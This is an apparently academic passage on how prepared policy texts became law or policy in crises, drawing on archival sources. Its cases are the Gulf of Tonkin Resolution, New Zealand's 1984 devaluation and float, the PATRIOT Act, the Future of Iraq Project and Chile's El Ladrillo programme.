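Kingdon studied slow, public debates about hospitals and transport, where officials have little advantage over outside specialists. Insiders had a much greater advantage with the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, because the decision took days, most of the facts were secret and the executive branch wrote the only text. Congress passed it on 7 August 1964, three days after American destroyers reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats. The next year President Lyndon Johnson used it to take the United States into a large war in Vietnam.

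Officials had drafted such a resolution in May. Critics of the war later said that officials kept the text in reserve until an incident occurred, but the documents support only part of that account.

### From an idea to a draft

In early 1964 the United States was supporting South Vietnam with money and military advisers against insurgents supplied by communist North Vietnam. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, cover that year in volumes titled *Military Pressures Against NVN* (North Vietnam). According to the volume for February to June, officials began studying in early February how to put pressure on the North. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, thought they were preparing for near-term action, but civilians from the State and Defense departments treated the work as a contingency exercise.

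In *Political Scenario in Support of Pressures on the North*, Forrestal (1964) planned the speeches and diplomacy that would accompany military action. He worked on the National Security Council staff and sent the paper on 31 March to McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. The plan had three stages: covert South Vietnamese attacks on the North, open South Vietnamese attacks with covert American help, and open American attacks. In the second stage, the president would brief members of Congress without asking them to do anything. He would ask for their support "and possibly a Congressional resolution" only in the third. Forrestal called the paper "a draft with no official standing" and did not include text for a resolution.

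A draft resolution followed in May, as communist forces advanced in Laos. It is dated 25 May, the day after senior officials met at the White House to discuss military action against North Vietnam. At about that time, the president's advisers dropped a thirty-day timetable leading to air strikes but kept a congressional resolution on their list of possible later steps.

The May draft of the resolution is 72 days older than the text that went to Congress, and even Forrestal's passing mention is only about four months older. People sometimes wrongly say that the administration had the resolution ready six months before the incident. Officials were just starting to plan pressure on the North then, so the error may come from confusing the planning with the drafting. Even the May draft wasn't ready to submit, because it authorised spending in two fiscal years but left the sums blank.

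### Why Johnson put it aside in June

On 1 and 2 June, fifty-five officials met in Honolulu to discuss Southeast Asia. They thought a congressional resolution would be necessary if the United States had to act over Laos, but they were in no hurry. In *The Honolulu Team Returns*, Bundy (1964) told Johnson on 3 June that nobody was recommending a major decision. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara were inclined to put off military action for at least several weeks.

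Work on the resolution continued anyway. William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, sent draft texts to the White House, and his brother McGeorge wrote a memorandum on whether to use one. *Presidential Decisions*, an internal government history (Wright and Kraemer, 1968), quotes the memorandum at length. McGeorge thought a resolution would give the administration more freedom to choose its course and would show foreign governments that the election campaign had not immobilised it. But passing one would take a major public campaign and would commit more American prestige to success in the region. The administration would also have to answer "disagreeable questions", such as whether the resolution was a blank cheque and what had changed to make it necessary.

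Bundy added that the government could do a great deal without a resolution, including sending troops to Thailand or South Vietnam if those governments asked. He judged that, without an "acute emergency", Congress would pass a resolution only within the next three weeks. If the situation changed drastically, the administration could ask for one in an emergency session. In Kingdon's terms, Bundy was describing a policy window that was about to close and the kind of event that would reopen it.

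Officials discussed the memorandum on 10 June without Johnson. Five days later Bundy sent Rusk and McNamara a set of papers that included an index of fourteen questions about a possible resolution, according to the document list in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume I, Vietnam, 1964*. Johnson then decided against widening the conflict and shelved the resolution. The party conventions were close, the situation in Laos and South Vietnam looked a little better, and the White House thought a resolution would deepen the American commitment. The next volume of the Pentagon Papers, *Military Pressures Against NVN* for July to October, describes the proposal as poorly received but not rejected outright, so officials could still bring it back.

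### The attack and the reported attack

On 2 August three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer *Maddox*, which was gathering intelligence off the coast. About two and a half days earlier, South Vietnamese commandos had raided two nearby islands under a covert programme that Americans had helped plan and equip. The Pentagon Papers conclude that the local North Vietnamese commander almost certainly thought the *Maddox* was part of the raiding force. There is little doubt that this attack happened, because the crew photographed the boats and recovered a bullet. Johnson sent a protest but didn't retaliate. He added a second destroyer to the patrol and ordered the ships to destroy any force that attacked them.

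On the night of 4 August the two destroyers reported another torpedo attack, based mostly on radar and sonar. At 9:12 that morning in Washington, McNamara had told Johnson about an intercepted message that suggested an attack was coming. By the end of a long lunch with his advisers, roughly six hours later, Johnson had decided to bomb North Vietnam.

Doubts reached Washington before the bombing began. Shortly before two o'clock, the American commander in the Pacific passed on a message from the ships that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful". The message said freak weather and an overeager sonar operator might explain them, and recommended a complete evaluation before any further action (Senate Historical Office, *Chairman J. William Fulbright and the 1964 Tonkin Gulf Resolution*, 2023). McNamara asked for more checks, and late in the afternoon he and the Joint Chiefs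 decided the evidence was sufficient. They relied partly on intercepted North Vietnamese messages and sailors' reports of seeing lights. American aircraft then flew 64 attack sorties against four boat bases and an oil depot.

It is now fairly clear that no attack took place on 4 August. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, reached that conclusion after re-examining the intercepts, in a study the agency declassified in 2005. The Pentagon Papers and Wright and Kraemer both treat the attack as real, but they were written in the 1960s and relied on the agency's original reports. The insider claim depends on what officials were told at the time, and they received reports of an attack. The episode is an extreme case of the advantage secret information gives, because the administration did not share its doubts with Congress, which had no independent way to check the reports.

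### What the earlier planning made possible

According to the Pentagon Papers, the air strike carried out recommendations that Johnson's principal advisers had made earlier that summer and then "placed on the shelf", and planning "down to detailed targeting" made the immediate reaction possible.

The record of the day suggests that the plans played a somewhat smaller role. According to Wright and Kraemer, the Pacific commander was still suggesting targets by telephone at eleven in the morning. McNamara also wanted the option of mining North Vietnamese ports, but the mines were in the Philippines and would take 48 hours to arrive. The carriers took longer than expected to launch their aircraft, which delayed Johnson's televised announcement by about two and a half hours. The existing target lists shortened the work, but officials still had to assemble the strike in a day.

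They agreed on it quickly. McGeorge Bundy recorded "an absence of significant disagreement" at the lunch. When Johnson asked the National Security Council for objections that evening, he heard none, even from George Ball, the under secretary of state who later argued against the war. Months of meetings had already settled most of what these officials might have disputed, which may have saved more time than the paperwork did.

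### How much of the May text survived?

The Pentagon Papers also claim that the shelved resolution proved useful "in largely the same language" two months later. Comparing the 25 May draft with the text Congress passed shows that this is an exaggeration.

| Subject | Draft of 25 May | Resolution of August |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for acting | North Vietnam's breaches of the Geneva agreements of 1954 and 1962 | Attacks on American ships, as part of a wider campaign of aggression |
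| What is vital to the United States | The independence of South Vietnam and Laos | Peace and security in Southeast Asia |
| Attacks on American forces | No clause | Congress supports "all necessary measures" to repel them and prevent further aggression |
| Countries the president may assist | South Vietnam and Laos, if they ask | Any country the Southeast Asian defence treaty covers, if it asks |
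| Means | "All measures", including armed forces, if the president finds them necessary | "All necessary steps", including armed force, as the president determines |
| Money and staff | Detailed provisions, with the sums left blank | None |
| Ending the authority | No clause | Congress can end it by concurrent resolution |

The central grant of power did survive. Both texts declare that the United States "is prepared" to use armed force to help a government that asks for it, and leave the decision to the president. The sentence on vital interests keeps its structure and some of its wording. The U.S. Senate's *Gulf of Tonkin Resolution* (1964), the bill introduced on 5 August, also repeats almost word for word a statement that the United States has no territorial, military or political ambitions in the region.

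Most of the rest of the August version is new. The May draft opens with eight recitals, chiefly about the Geneva agreements, and ends with pages on foreign-aid funds and the pay of civilian staff. The August version is much shorter and covers more countries. Its first operative clause, on attacks against American forces, has no counterpart in the May draft because no such attack had happened by then.

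The State Department drafted a suggested text on the afternoon of 4 August. At 6:45 that evening Johnson read a draft to sixteen congressional leaders, and officials then revised it further in response to their comments. Some of the changes may have come from further drafts that William Bundy had supplied in June. Johnson told the leaders, "We have taken the resolutions you have had in the past." This was partly true. The administration used as models the laws in which Congress had given President Eisenhower similar authority over Formosa, now Taiwan, in 1955 and over the Middle East in 1957. These laws were public, so any competent lawyer outside government could have drafted a resolution from them in an afternoon.

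The resolution's purpose had also changed. In May and June, officials wanted it to build support for escalating pressure on North Vietnam. By August, according to the Pentagon Papers, Johnson wanted it "to solidify support for his overall Vietnam policy" during an election campaign. He was presenting himself as the candidate of restraint, and the resolution let him look firm too.

### Three hours of debate

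Johnson sent his request to Congress on 5 August. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and was a friend of the president, took charge of the resolution in the Senate. His committee and the Armed Services Committee questioned Rusk, McNamara and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs for little more than an hour and a half on 6 August. Fulbright then secured an agreement to limit the debate to three hours, whereas the Senate had debated the Middle East resolution for thirteen days in 1957.

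Senators asked the disagreeable questions that Bundy had predicted. John Sherman Cooper asked whether the text let the president use force that could lead to war. "That is the way I would interpret it", Fulbright answered, though he assured senators that the administration did not intend to widen the conflict. Wayne Morse, who had a tip from a Pentagon officer, asked whether the covert raids had provoked North Vietnam, and McNamara denied that they had. On 7 August the Senate passed the resolution 88 to 2 and the House passed it 416 to 0. Johnson signed it on 10 August.

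The case resembles Romer and Rosenthal's school-budget vote, with Congress in the position of the residents. In June, Congress could have rejected a resolution with little harm to itself. After the reports of 4 August, a rejection would have made the country look divided just after an attack on its ships. The administration could therefore get a text passed that covered more countries than the May draft, without a long public campaign.

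After winning the November election, Johnson relied on the resolution early in 1965 to begin sustained bombing of the North and to send combat troops. By the end of that year, more than 150,000 were in South Vietnam. This was the kind of escalation for which officials had first proposed the resolution. Congress repealed it in 1971.

### Routine planning or a pretext?

Once the earlier drafts became known, critics suspected that the administration had wanted an incident and perhaps arranged one. In a prepared statement to the Foreign Relations Committee on 20 February 1968, McNamara replied that the patrol had a legitimate purpose, that the attacks were unprovoked, that the second attack had happened and that the evidence had been sufficient at the time. Most historians would now reject his claim that the second attack happened, and the covert raids make it hard to accept without qualification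 that the attacks were unprovoked.

Officials also defended the preparations as ordinary staff work. The Pentagon Papers attribute the target lists to "routine contingency planning accomplished in June and July". They also give reasons to doubt that anyone staged the incident. After the attack of 2 August, the navy increased the patrol's minimum distance from the coast from 8 to 11 nautical miles. One of the two carriers that launched the strike was still on its way from Hong Kong. The usual files contain no sign of the meetings and memoranda that normally precede a planned series of new measures. McNamara commissioned this history, so its verdict on his conduct calls for some caution, but these points are specific and hard to explain away.

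The June documents also fit the contingency account. An administration that had settled on using the resolution would probably have filled in the sums, and its national security adviser would have had less reason to list ways of managing without it. But calling the drafting "routine" leaves out how much the officials wanted the measures they had drafted. The president's main advisers on Southeast Asia had all recommended them, and the Pentagon Papers accept that the administration "promptly exploited" the incident. Officials can draft a plan as a precaution, hope to use it and seize the first opportunity without having created it.

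### The same officials in June and August

The resolution was a staff-held plan: officials wrote it and kept it as part of their jobs. They were in government well before August, and a revised version became law eight days after the first attack, so in a simple count it is a success for insiders.

The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution is weak evidence that crises adopt insiders' ideas, though, because the planning was secret and no outsider could have offered a rival text for the same purpose. The case can't show that insiders' plans do better than outsiders' plans, only that insiders can act very quickly when they alone know what is happening.

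McGeorge Bundy, William Bundy, Rusk and McNamara held the same posts in June 1964, when Johnson shelved the resolution, as in August, when he sent one to Congress, so their positions can't explain why his decision changed. The reported attacks made it politically easier to act, and Johnson found a use for the resolution that suited his campaign.

The plan's failure in June may not count against the insider claim, which concerns crises, because it is debatable whether there was a crisis then. The communist advance in Laos was serious enough to prompt the first draft, a White House meeting of senior officials and the Honolulu conference. If it was a crisis, the same people's plan failed in one crisis and succeeded in the next. Neither reading refutes the strong form of the claim, which allows for insiders' plans that fail.

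Johnson also chose among his insiders' proposals. On 4 August he rejected mining the ports and attacking Haiphong, the North's main harbour. Later that month the Joint Chiefs proposed a continuous, escalating air campaign. At a White House meeting on 7 September, the Pentagon's civilian and military leaders argued for starting one immediately. Johnson turned them down because the State Department, the CIA and his own staff thought the South Vietnamese government was too weak to withstand the fighting that would follow.

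## What happened to other plans that officials had ready?

Officials in other crises had less control over what happened to their plans than Johnson's advisers had in August 1964. In 1984 New Zealand's Treasury gave a new government much the same advice its predecessor had resisted for years. In September 2001 the US Justice Department sent Congress a long list of new powers, and Congress rewrote many of them. In 2002 and 2003 the State Department sponsored a large study of how to govern Iraq after Saddam Hussein, but the Pentagon, which ran the occupation, made little use of it.

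### New Zealand's currency crisis

On 14 June 1984 Robert Muldoon, New Zealand's prime minister and finance minister, called a snap election. The country had a fixed exchange rate, and many currency dealers expected a devaluation after the vote. They could buy foreign currency at the old rate and sell it back at a profit once the New Zealand dollar fell. The next day the Reserve Bank, the country's central bank, sold them NZ$256 million of foreign currency and had only $240 million left that it could use quickly. In *From Run to Float*, the economist Brian Easton (1989) reconstructed these weeks from official papers, most of which he obtained under the Official Information Act.

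On 17 June officials sent Muldoon six options in order of preference. The first was a 15 per cent devaluation followed by a "crawling peg", a rate that the authorities adjust in small steps. Muldoon later pointed out that a paper of December 1982 had already contained the same figure, and officials had argued for devaluation again in February 1984. He refused to devalue in June and took the second option, under which the Reserve Bank agreed to sell foreign currency on a future date at the current rate. This eased the pressure for a few weeks. But financiers soon learned what officials had advised, which made them more confident that a devaluation was coming, and in the last week of the campaign the country lost about $100 million a day.

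Labour won on 14 July with 56 seats to 37 for Muldoon's National Party, according to the government history site NZHistory. The next day officials reported that the reserves would run out within seven days at the previous week's pace, and they recommended a 20 per cent devaluation. Muldoon, still in office as caretaker, refused. He and David Lange, the incoming prime minister, took opposite sides in television interviews on 16 July, which are preserved in NZ On Screen's *eyewitness news devaluation 1984*. Muldoon then relented. Easton dates the devaluation to 17 July, but Croaking Cassandra's *1984 and all that* (2019), a post on a New Zealand economics blog, dates the announcement to 18 July.

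The same blog's *not on the brink of bankruptcy* (2024) argues that the government was nowhere near insolvency in 1984, unlike in the 1930s, when its debt went well over 200 per cent of GDP. The run on the dollar made a devaluation hard to avoid, but it didn't force anyone to change the tax system or cut farm subsidies. The NZ Herald suggests that the events of June and July helped the later reforms indirectly, by making the public more willing to accept drastic change, and that the reforms would otherwise have been slower and narrower.

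### What the Treasury supplied and what Douglas already wanted

The New Zealand Treasury had a text ready for those later reforms, *Economic Management* (1984), which officials wrote before the election as a briefing for whoever won. They pointed out that the economy had grown at less than half the average rate for developed countries over ten years and that the budget deficit had reached 8.7 per cent of GDP. They blamed inconsistent policies and a habit of adding controls to suppress the symptoms. Their advice included ending controls on interest rates, reducing the deficit, speeding up the removal of import protection, planning for a floating currency and broadening the tax base, a reform that Johan Christensen later studied.

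The briefing was less detailed than a programme of laws. It described itself as "a framework for approaching economic management" and suggested specific decisions only where the case seemed clear-cut. On tax concessions, for example, its first step was simply to publish a list of them in the Budget. Some chapters were ready for a government to act on, while others still needed months of work.

Roger Douglas, Labour's finance minister, had favoured devaluation for some time, as had the Treasury. Douglas had advocated it in a 1980 manifesto and again in an October 1983 paper. He had removed it from his proposed policy by mid-February 1984, but Easton doubts that he had given up the idea. Labour as a whole had no settled exchange-rate policy. Officials therefore added the figure of 20 per cent and the urgency to an idea that Douglas already supported.

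Floating the dollar is harder to attribute. In February 1984 Douglas still supported a fixed rate, set lower. By July he wanted to float immediately, and two of Easton's sources said officials talked him out of it because the supporting policies weren't in place. The officials contributed the order of work. In a letter to Lange on 15 July, they said the government first had to free interest rates, get its budget and monetary policy right, and review the arrangements for currency dealers. The government took up each of these over the following months. Douglas also abolished the controls on moving money abroad on 21 December, although the Reserve Bank had told him three days earlier that a more flexible exchange rate was too urgent to wait for their removal.

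The final decision shows how much a renewed crisis could strengthen officials' influence. At a meeting on 21 February 1985, Douglas said he favoured a float with the Reserve Bank ready to intervene, at least early on. Within days dealers were selling the New Zealand dollar again. On Saturday 2 March officials recommended a float from the Monday with almost no intervention, and the government adopted this rather than the float Douglas had favoured. The papers Easton saw contain no record of Douglas's reasons for dropping intervention, so he may have changed his own mind.

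Officials had also narrowed the choice earlier. The Treasury's chapter on exchange rates described only two options, a rigidly fixed rate and a float, with nothing in between. After the run of June and July, few people would have defended a fixed rate, so Easton concluded that the new government in effect had one option. He later corrected part of his account after reading several paragraphs that the Reserve Bank had left out of the published version of its briefing, where he found that the Bank had been much keener on floating than he had thought.

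Merv Pope, an economist outside government, had published a warning that the currency would rise too far after a float and hurt exporters. The currency did rise. Easton, a critic of the float, noted that the Reserve Bank's main study of the subject, forty pages long, did not cite Pope's paper. He suggested that economists outside government were wrong to believe, as they still did then, that officials read their work.

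### The same advice to a different minister

The New Zealand case, unlike most, shows one office giving similar advice to two ministers. In February 1986 Douglas released the briefing that the Treasury had given Muldoon after the 1981 election. According to Louissor's *Treasury warned*, Douglas said it contained essentially the same advice as the 1984 document. He had a political motive for saying so, but The Press' *Towards a painful Budget* (1984) had already said that Labour was likely to adopt policies the Treasury had urged on successive governments for years.

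The two sets of advice weren't identical. Easton thought that officials had phrased their exchange-rate advice to suit Muldoon's taste for controls, then used the change of government to say what they really wanted. Muldoon, however, complained that Labour had published selective extracts, and said the factual material in the full documents was broadly consistent with his own policies (*Financial disclosure seen as 'habitual hypocrisy'*, a newspaper report from August 1984).

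June and July 1984 make a closer comparison, because officials recommended devaluation in both months. Muldoon refused in June, and the incoming Labour leaders accepted in July. The change of leaders wasn't the only difference, since the reserves were in worse shape by July. But Muldoon was still resisting on 16 July, when he knew that the reserves might last only days. The Treasury and the Reserve Bank had the expertise, the text and regular access to him throughout, but that wasn't enough to get a devaluation while he disagreed.

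### How fast did Congress pass the PATRIOT Act?

The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the American government's powers of surveillance, detention and financial investigation, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Senators acted first, attaching a Combating Terrorism Act to a spending bill on 13 September after about thirty minutes of debate. Only Patrick Leahy dissented, because he wanted more time to study it (Wong, 2005, *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*). By 24 September the administration had put its own draft before the House Judiciary Committee. The Senate passed its version on 11 October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act*, and President George W. Bush signed the final text on 26 October.

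That pace suggests that the Justice Department started with material it already had. Attorney General John Ashcroft came close to admitting this at the House Judiciary Committee's hearing on 24 September. According to the official transcript, *Administration's Draft Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001* (2001), he called the proposals "long overdue improvements" and said in the next sentence that they were "not a wish list". He complained that existing surveillance laws dated from the era of rotary telephones, a problem officials would have noticed well before September.

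Critics went further and accused the department of reviving requests that Congress had turned down. In a letter that appears in History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), a New York Law School professor recalled that many observers saw the bill as a collection of proposals "repeatedly rejected in the past". The professor names no provisions, though, so the letter doesn't establish which powers the department had sought and been refused. Establishing that would require, for each clause, an earlier bill containing it and a record of its defeat. Without that evidence, the Act is probably a case of officials reusing prepared text, but how much of it was old is unknown.

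Few people did the drafting. Wong cites Morton Halperin's account that Ashcroft's staff wrote the draft alone and bypassed the budget office, which would normally have collected comments from other agencies. Viet Dinh, the assistant attorney general for legal policy, later replied that the administration had listened to a coalition of concerned groups while drafting.

### What Congress changed

Three days before Bush signed the Act, Democratic staff of the House Judiciary Committee compared the final bill with the administration's proposal, section by section. Their analysis, the House Judiciary Democratic Staff's *H.R. 3162* (2001), makes it possible to count the changes in the title on surveillance. It has 25 sections, of which 17 dealt with something the administration had proposed. Congress passed six of those as proposed and altered eleven, mostly by narrowing them. The other eight were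 additions. Some of the most important changes, including one on immigration from another title, were these:

| Subject | What the administration proposed | What Congress passed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-intelligence surveillance | Permitted if gathering intelligence is "a" purpose | Permitted if it is a "significant" purpose |
| Telling people about a search | Investigators may delay notice as they see fit | Delay only if notice would do harm, and for a reasonable period |
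| Business records | Officials may demand them by administrative subpoena | Officials need an order from the foreign-intelligence court |
| Detaining foreign terrorism suspects | No time limit | Charge within seven days or release |
| Expiry | None | Many surveillance powers lapse on 31 December 2005 |

According to the staff's list, the expiry clause covered twelve sections and part of a thirteenth. The House had asked for the powers to expire after five years and the Senate for no expiry date, but the final text set four years. After the deadline, investigators could still use the powers for offences committed before it. Congress also dropped some requests, including one that would have let the FBI use wiretap evidence about Americans that it had gathered abroad in violation of the Fourth Amendment.

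The staff worked for people who had negotiated these changes and had reason to make them look substantial. Two of the additions expanded surveillance rather than protecting civil liberties, by letting investigators use wiretaps for more terrorism offences and for computer fraud. When the expiry date forced a second debate, the administration argued for keeping every power intact, according to *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society*. Congress reauthorised the Act in March 2006.

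Even so, the Justice Department got noticeably less than it asked for, even though few members of Congress wanted to look weak on terrorism. Romer and Rosenthal's model offers a reason, since the department had a rival in drafting the bill. F. James Sensenbrenner, the committee's Republican chairman, told the hearing that staff from both parties were already writing their own version. That competition ended before the final vote. Senate leaders allowed only three floor amendments, all by Russ Feingold, so the changes to the administration's text came from a small group of negotiators.

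### The Future of Iraq Project

The State Department began planning for Iraq after Saddam Hussein in October 2001, almost a year and a half before the invasion. Thomas Warrick, who directed the project, recruited more than 200 Iraqi lawyers, engineers, doctors and other experts. Hassen (2006), in *New State Department Releases on the "Future of Iraq" Project*, summarises the project records obtained by the National Security Archive, a research group. The department set up 17 working groups, 14 of which met, and held 33 meetings between July 2002 and early April 2003. It notified Congress of $5 million in funding for the work, which filled 1,200 pages in 13 volumes.

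Most of the authors were Iraqis living abroad rather than American officials. The project therefore falls into the category of outsiders' work with allies in one ministry, even though the State Department organised it and kept the results.

Several groups foresaw what went wrong. The transitional justice group warned that criminals might kill and loot after the regime fell. The economy group wanted electricity restored at once because water and jobs depended on it. The democratic principles group supported removing Saddam's Ba'ath Party from public life but wanted to keep the administrative structure. It also feared that soldiers without work could become "a destabilizing element". In May 2003 Paul Bremer, who headed the occupation authority, dismantled the party's structures and barred its members from positions of authority, and he soon disbanded the army as well. That September he opened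 Iraq to foreign investment, as the economy group had advised, though he may not have got the idea from its report.

By then the State Department had long since lost charge of post-war planning. On 20 January 2003 Bush signed a directive that gave the job to a new Pentagon office. Some groups had not yet finished their work. The transitional justice report is dated March, the month of the invasion, and the last meetings took place in early April. In May Bremer's authority replaced the Pentagon office, so anyone hoping to promote the reports had to start again with new people.

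### Rivalry, or no plan to use?

Feisal Istrabadi, an Iraqi-American lawyer who took part in the project, told The Foreign Service Journal (2004) that the Pentagon avoided it simply because it belonged to the State Department, and that Pentagon officials saw its members "as part of 'them'". A senior defence official conceded in October 2003 that the work was "mostly ignored", though other Pentagon officials denied it.

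The Pentagon's defenders replied that no plan existed for it to ignore. David Kay, who later led the search for Iraqi weapons, called the study "not a plan to hand to a task force". Douglas Feith, then the Pentagon's head of policy, argues in *misconception 5* of War and Decision that the groups wrote concept papers, which sometimes set out competing views without choosing between them. He adds that no State Department official presented the reports to the National Security Council or its senior committees as a proposal for governing Iraq.

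Feith was defending his own department, but the study's contents largely support him on this point. The groups produced over 200 pages on transitional justice and six on education. The public health group met for two days, and the refugee group never met at all. When asked what role Islam should have in the new state, the democratic principles group left the question to the Iraqi people, which was a reasonable answer but not one an occupying army could carry out. Most of the study therefore doesn't meet the definition of a prepared idea used here. The draft laws for trying Saddam and his associates are the most likely exception.

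It's harder to excuse the Pentagon for neglecting the study's warnings. It didn't need an operational plan to act on the warning that looting would follow the fall of the government, and it could have turned parts of the study into orders if it had wanted to. The study was too vague to implement as it stood, but the people best placed to make it more specific had little interest in doing so before the war. After Baghdad fell, some people in the occupation authority found the study useful, and one senior official called it "our bible".

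### Which office held the plan?

| Plan | Office that held it | Who had to agree | Their view | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic reform in New Zealand, to July 1984 | Treasury | Muldoon | Opposed | Mostly refused |
| Economic reform in New Zealand, from July 1984 | Treasury | Douglas and the cabinet | Largely in favour | Main exchange-rate and interest-rate advice adopted |
| American anti-terrorism powers, 2001 | Justice Department | Congress | In favour, with reservations | Adopted with many changes |
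| Post-war Iraq, 2003 | State Department | Pentagon | Little interest | Little used |

As it stands, the insider claim counts all four rows as plans with someone inside government, which hides the main difference between Iraq and the others. Finance ministries advise on exchange rates, and the Justice Department proposes changes to criminal law, so their officials could submit a text to the decision-makers without permission. Warrick and his colleagues could do the same until the directive of January 2003. They kept their government jobs afterwards, but on Iraq they were in nearly the same position as a think tank. Being inside government seems to help a plan mainly when the officials who hold it work in the office responsible for the decision.

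The Iraqi study was also the least finished of these plans, so it might have failed because of its quality rather than because of which office held it. An office that expects to carry out a plan has more reason to settle the details, and three cases are too few to separate the two explanations. New Zealand offers better evidence on the second condition, the minister's agreement, because the minister changed while the office and most of its advice stayed the same. It also shows that the minister need not have been in office before the crisis, since Douglas arrived with the election, when officials already had the text.

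New Zealand's departments brief the incoming minister after every election, so Treasury officials whose advice Muldoon had rejected could count on a hearing from his successor within days of the vote, whoever that was. Outsiders can also wait for a sympathetic minister, but they have no such routine briefing.

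## How did Chile's El Ladrillo become government policy?

Unlike New Zealand's Treasury officials, the Chilean economists who wrote El Ladrillo ("the brick") had no routine access to ministers, because most worked at universities and they opposed the government of the day. Their programme reached the new government through the navy, after the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973. The economists soon got government posts, but the regime took about eighteen months to adopt the abrupt programme they wanted and never adopted some of their proposals.

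### From Chicago to a campaign programme

In March 1956 the Catholic University in Santiago signed an agreement with the University of Chicago, whose economists were known for favouring free markets. The American government's aid agency supported the arrangement, according to Guajardo Soto's *Neoliberalism as a capitalist revolution in Chile* (2019). Selected Chilean students went to Chicago for postgraduate training. The original aim was to give the Catholic University at least four full-time economics professors. Sergio de Castro, who earned his doctorate at Chicago and became dean of economics in Santiago, tells the story in his prologue to *El Ladrillo* (Centro de Estudios Públicos, 1992), the text's first public edition.

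In 1967 and 1968 the professors taught a course for leading businessmen, who then asked them to help write an economic programme for Jorge Alessandri, the conservative candidate in the 1970 presidential election. The group proposed opening the economy to trade, freeing prices and creating a new pension system. De Castro presented the programme to Alessandri's main advisers between April and June 1970. The businessmen running the campaign said they agreed with it but wanted much more gradual reforms. The economists thought gradual reform would fail and politicians would then abandon it.

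In some accounts, Alessandri rejected the programme. According to de Castro, however, Alessandri called the differences mostly semantic and asked everyone to keep helping, though de Castro admitted that he could not say how much of the programme the candidate had accepted. Allende won the election, and the economists went back to teaching.

### The text of 1973

Emilio Sanfuentes, who had directed the research centre behind the first programme, persuaded the group to update it. From March 1973 they met about one evening a week, and later more often. The economy was deteriorating quickly. By their figures, the amount of money in circulation more than tripled in the year to April 1973, mainly because the government was printing money to cover the losses of state-run companies.

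El Ladrillo blamed policies dating from the 1930s, which it argued Allende had taken to an extreme. Its main example was foreign trade. Governments had kept the dollar cheap, which made imported food cheap and exports unprofitable. The cheap dollar also encouraged more imports than the country could pay for, so governments put high tariffs on luxuries and other inessential goods. Chilean firms then made those goods at high cost for a small home market, while farming stagnated. Studies from 1968 and 1969 suggested that, for wheat growers, these policies were equivalent to an extra 48 per cent tax on wages and profits.

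To reverse this, El Ladrillo proposed raising the price of the dollar to a realistic level, keeping it there in real terms, and reducing all tariffs in steps to a single rate of about 30 per cent. It also proposed freeing most prices, closing the budget deficit, replacing the sales tax with a value added tax and letting pension funds compete for workers' savings. It warned that adopting only some of these measures could do serious harm. By its reasoning, for example, cutting tariffs while the dollar stayed cheap would cause a surge in imports.

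El Ladrillo recommended starting all its reforms on the first day. It argued that people accept sacrifices most readily when a government is new, and that they would blame the hardship on the previous government. It predicted some unemployment but said this would be brief and less serious than it looked.

El Ladrillo was more specific than the New Zealand Treasury's briefing, but it was unfinished on the day of the coup. De Castro recalled that the first drafts on public works, housing and mining were still on the typist's desk and in the typewriter. Someone may also have revised other chapters after the coup, since one passage in the version that Centro de Estudios Públicos printed refers to Allende's government as the "past government".

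El Ladrillo listed growth "within a truly democratic regime" among its aims. It assumed a government of national conciliation whose authority most people accepted, rather than a dictatorship.

### The route through the navy

De Castro wrote that only one member of the group had contact with the navy's high command. He said the others did not even suspect it and were very surprised to find that the junta, the commanders who took power, had their document. He didn't name the member, but other accounts usually identify him as Sanfuentes, who is said to have passed the work to Roberto Kelly, a retired naval officer.

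Kelly's part is better documented. *Tecnócratas y políticos en un régimen autoritario* (Huneeus, 1998), which draws on the junta's secret minutes, describes him as the man who put the economists in touch with Admiral José Toribio Merino, the navy's member of the junta. The 1992 edition of *El Ladrillo* reproduces photographs of the copy the navy received.

We should be cautious about de Castro's claim that the other authors didn't know where the text was going. Anyone who knew had helped to prepare for a coup, so he had a reason to describe the group as innocent. If he was right, most of them were writing for whichever government came next.

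A related team of economists had been writing surveys of the economy, which it also gave to opposition members of Congress. According to de Castro, these surveys became the basis of the October 1973 statement on public finances by the regime's first finance minister, Rear Admiral Lorenzo Gotuzzo. So the new government was using the economists' work within weeks, well before it accepted their whole programme.

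The coup began a dictatorship under General Augusto Pinochet that lasted until 1990. Its forces killed or forcibly disappeared more than 3,000 people, and official commissions later recognised about 38,000 survivors of political imprisonment and torture.

### Advisers first, ministers later

At its second session, on 13 September, the junta agreed to choose the director of ODEPLAN, the national planning office, "with the greatest care". According to Huneeus, this was the only appointment outside the foreign ministry that it examined in this way. Three days later it put Merino in charge of economic matters. Kelly became director of ODEPLAN, which added an introduction to El Ladrillo in the third week of September and distributed nearly 200 numbered copies.

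De Castro wrote that the programme's first effect was to move almost all its authors from universities into public service. De Castro himself started as an adviser to Fernando Léniz, the economy minister, under a contract between ODEPLAN and the Catholic University for a study of extreme poverty. According to the cover note to the 1992 edition, de Castro became economy minister in 1974, but Léniz held that post until April 1975. De Castro was finance minister from the end of 1976 until 1982.

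ODEPLAN gave the group a lasting advantage by recruiting young professionals, training them in administration, giving them a political education and placing them in ministries and regional governments. It was an unusual personnel pipeline because a government office ran it. Miguel Kast, an economist and former student leader who joined a few weeks after the coup, became its main organiser and eventually its director.

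Most of the support went to the Catholic University, which signed fourteen agreements worth about $12.7 million with ODEPLAN between 1973 and 1989. ODEPLAN signed none with the economics institute of the University of Chile, some of whose economists opposed the regime.

### The turn of 1975

The regime devalued the currency and freed most prices in its first months, and it began to lower tariffs. But it moved slowly on public spending and the money supply. Some officers wanted the state to keep a large role in the economy, and Raúl Sáez, a senior economic minister, preferred gradual change. Prices still rose several-fold in 1974. The price of copper, the main export, then fell sharply.

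In April 1975 Jorge Cauas, the finance minister, announced deep and immediate spending cuts. Cauas had not helped write El Ladrillo. De Castro replaced Léniz as economy minister the same month. Output fell by about 13 per cent that year and unemployment rose steeply, so El Ladrillo had badly underestimated how severe the transition would be.

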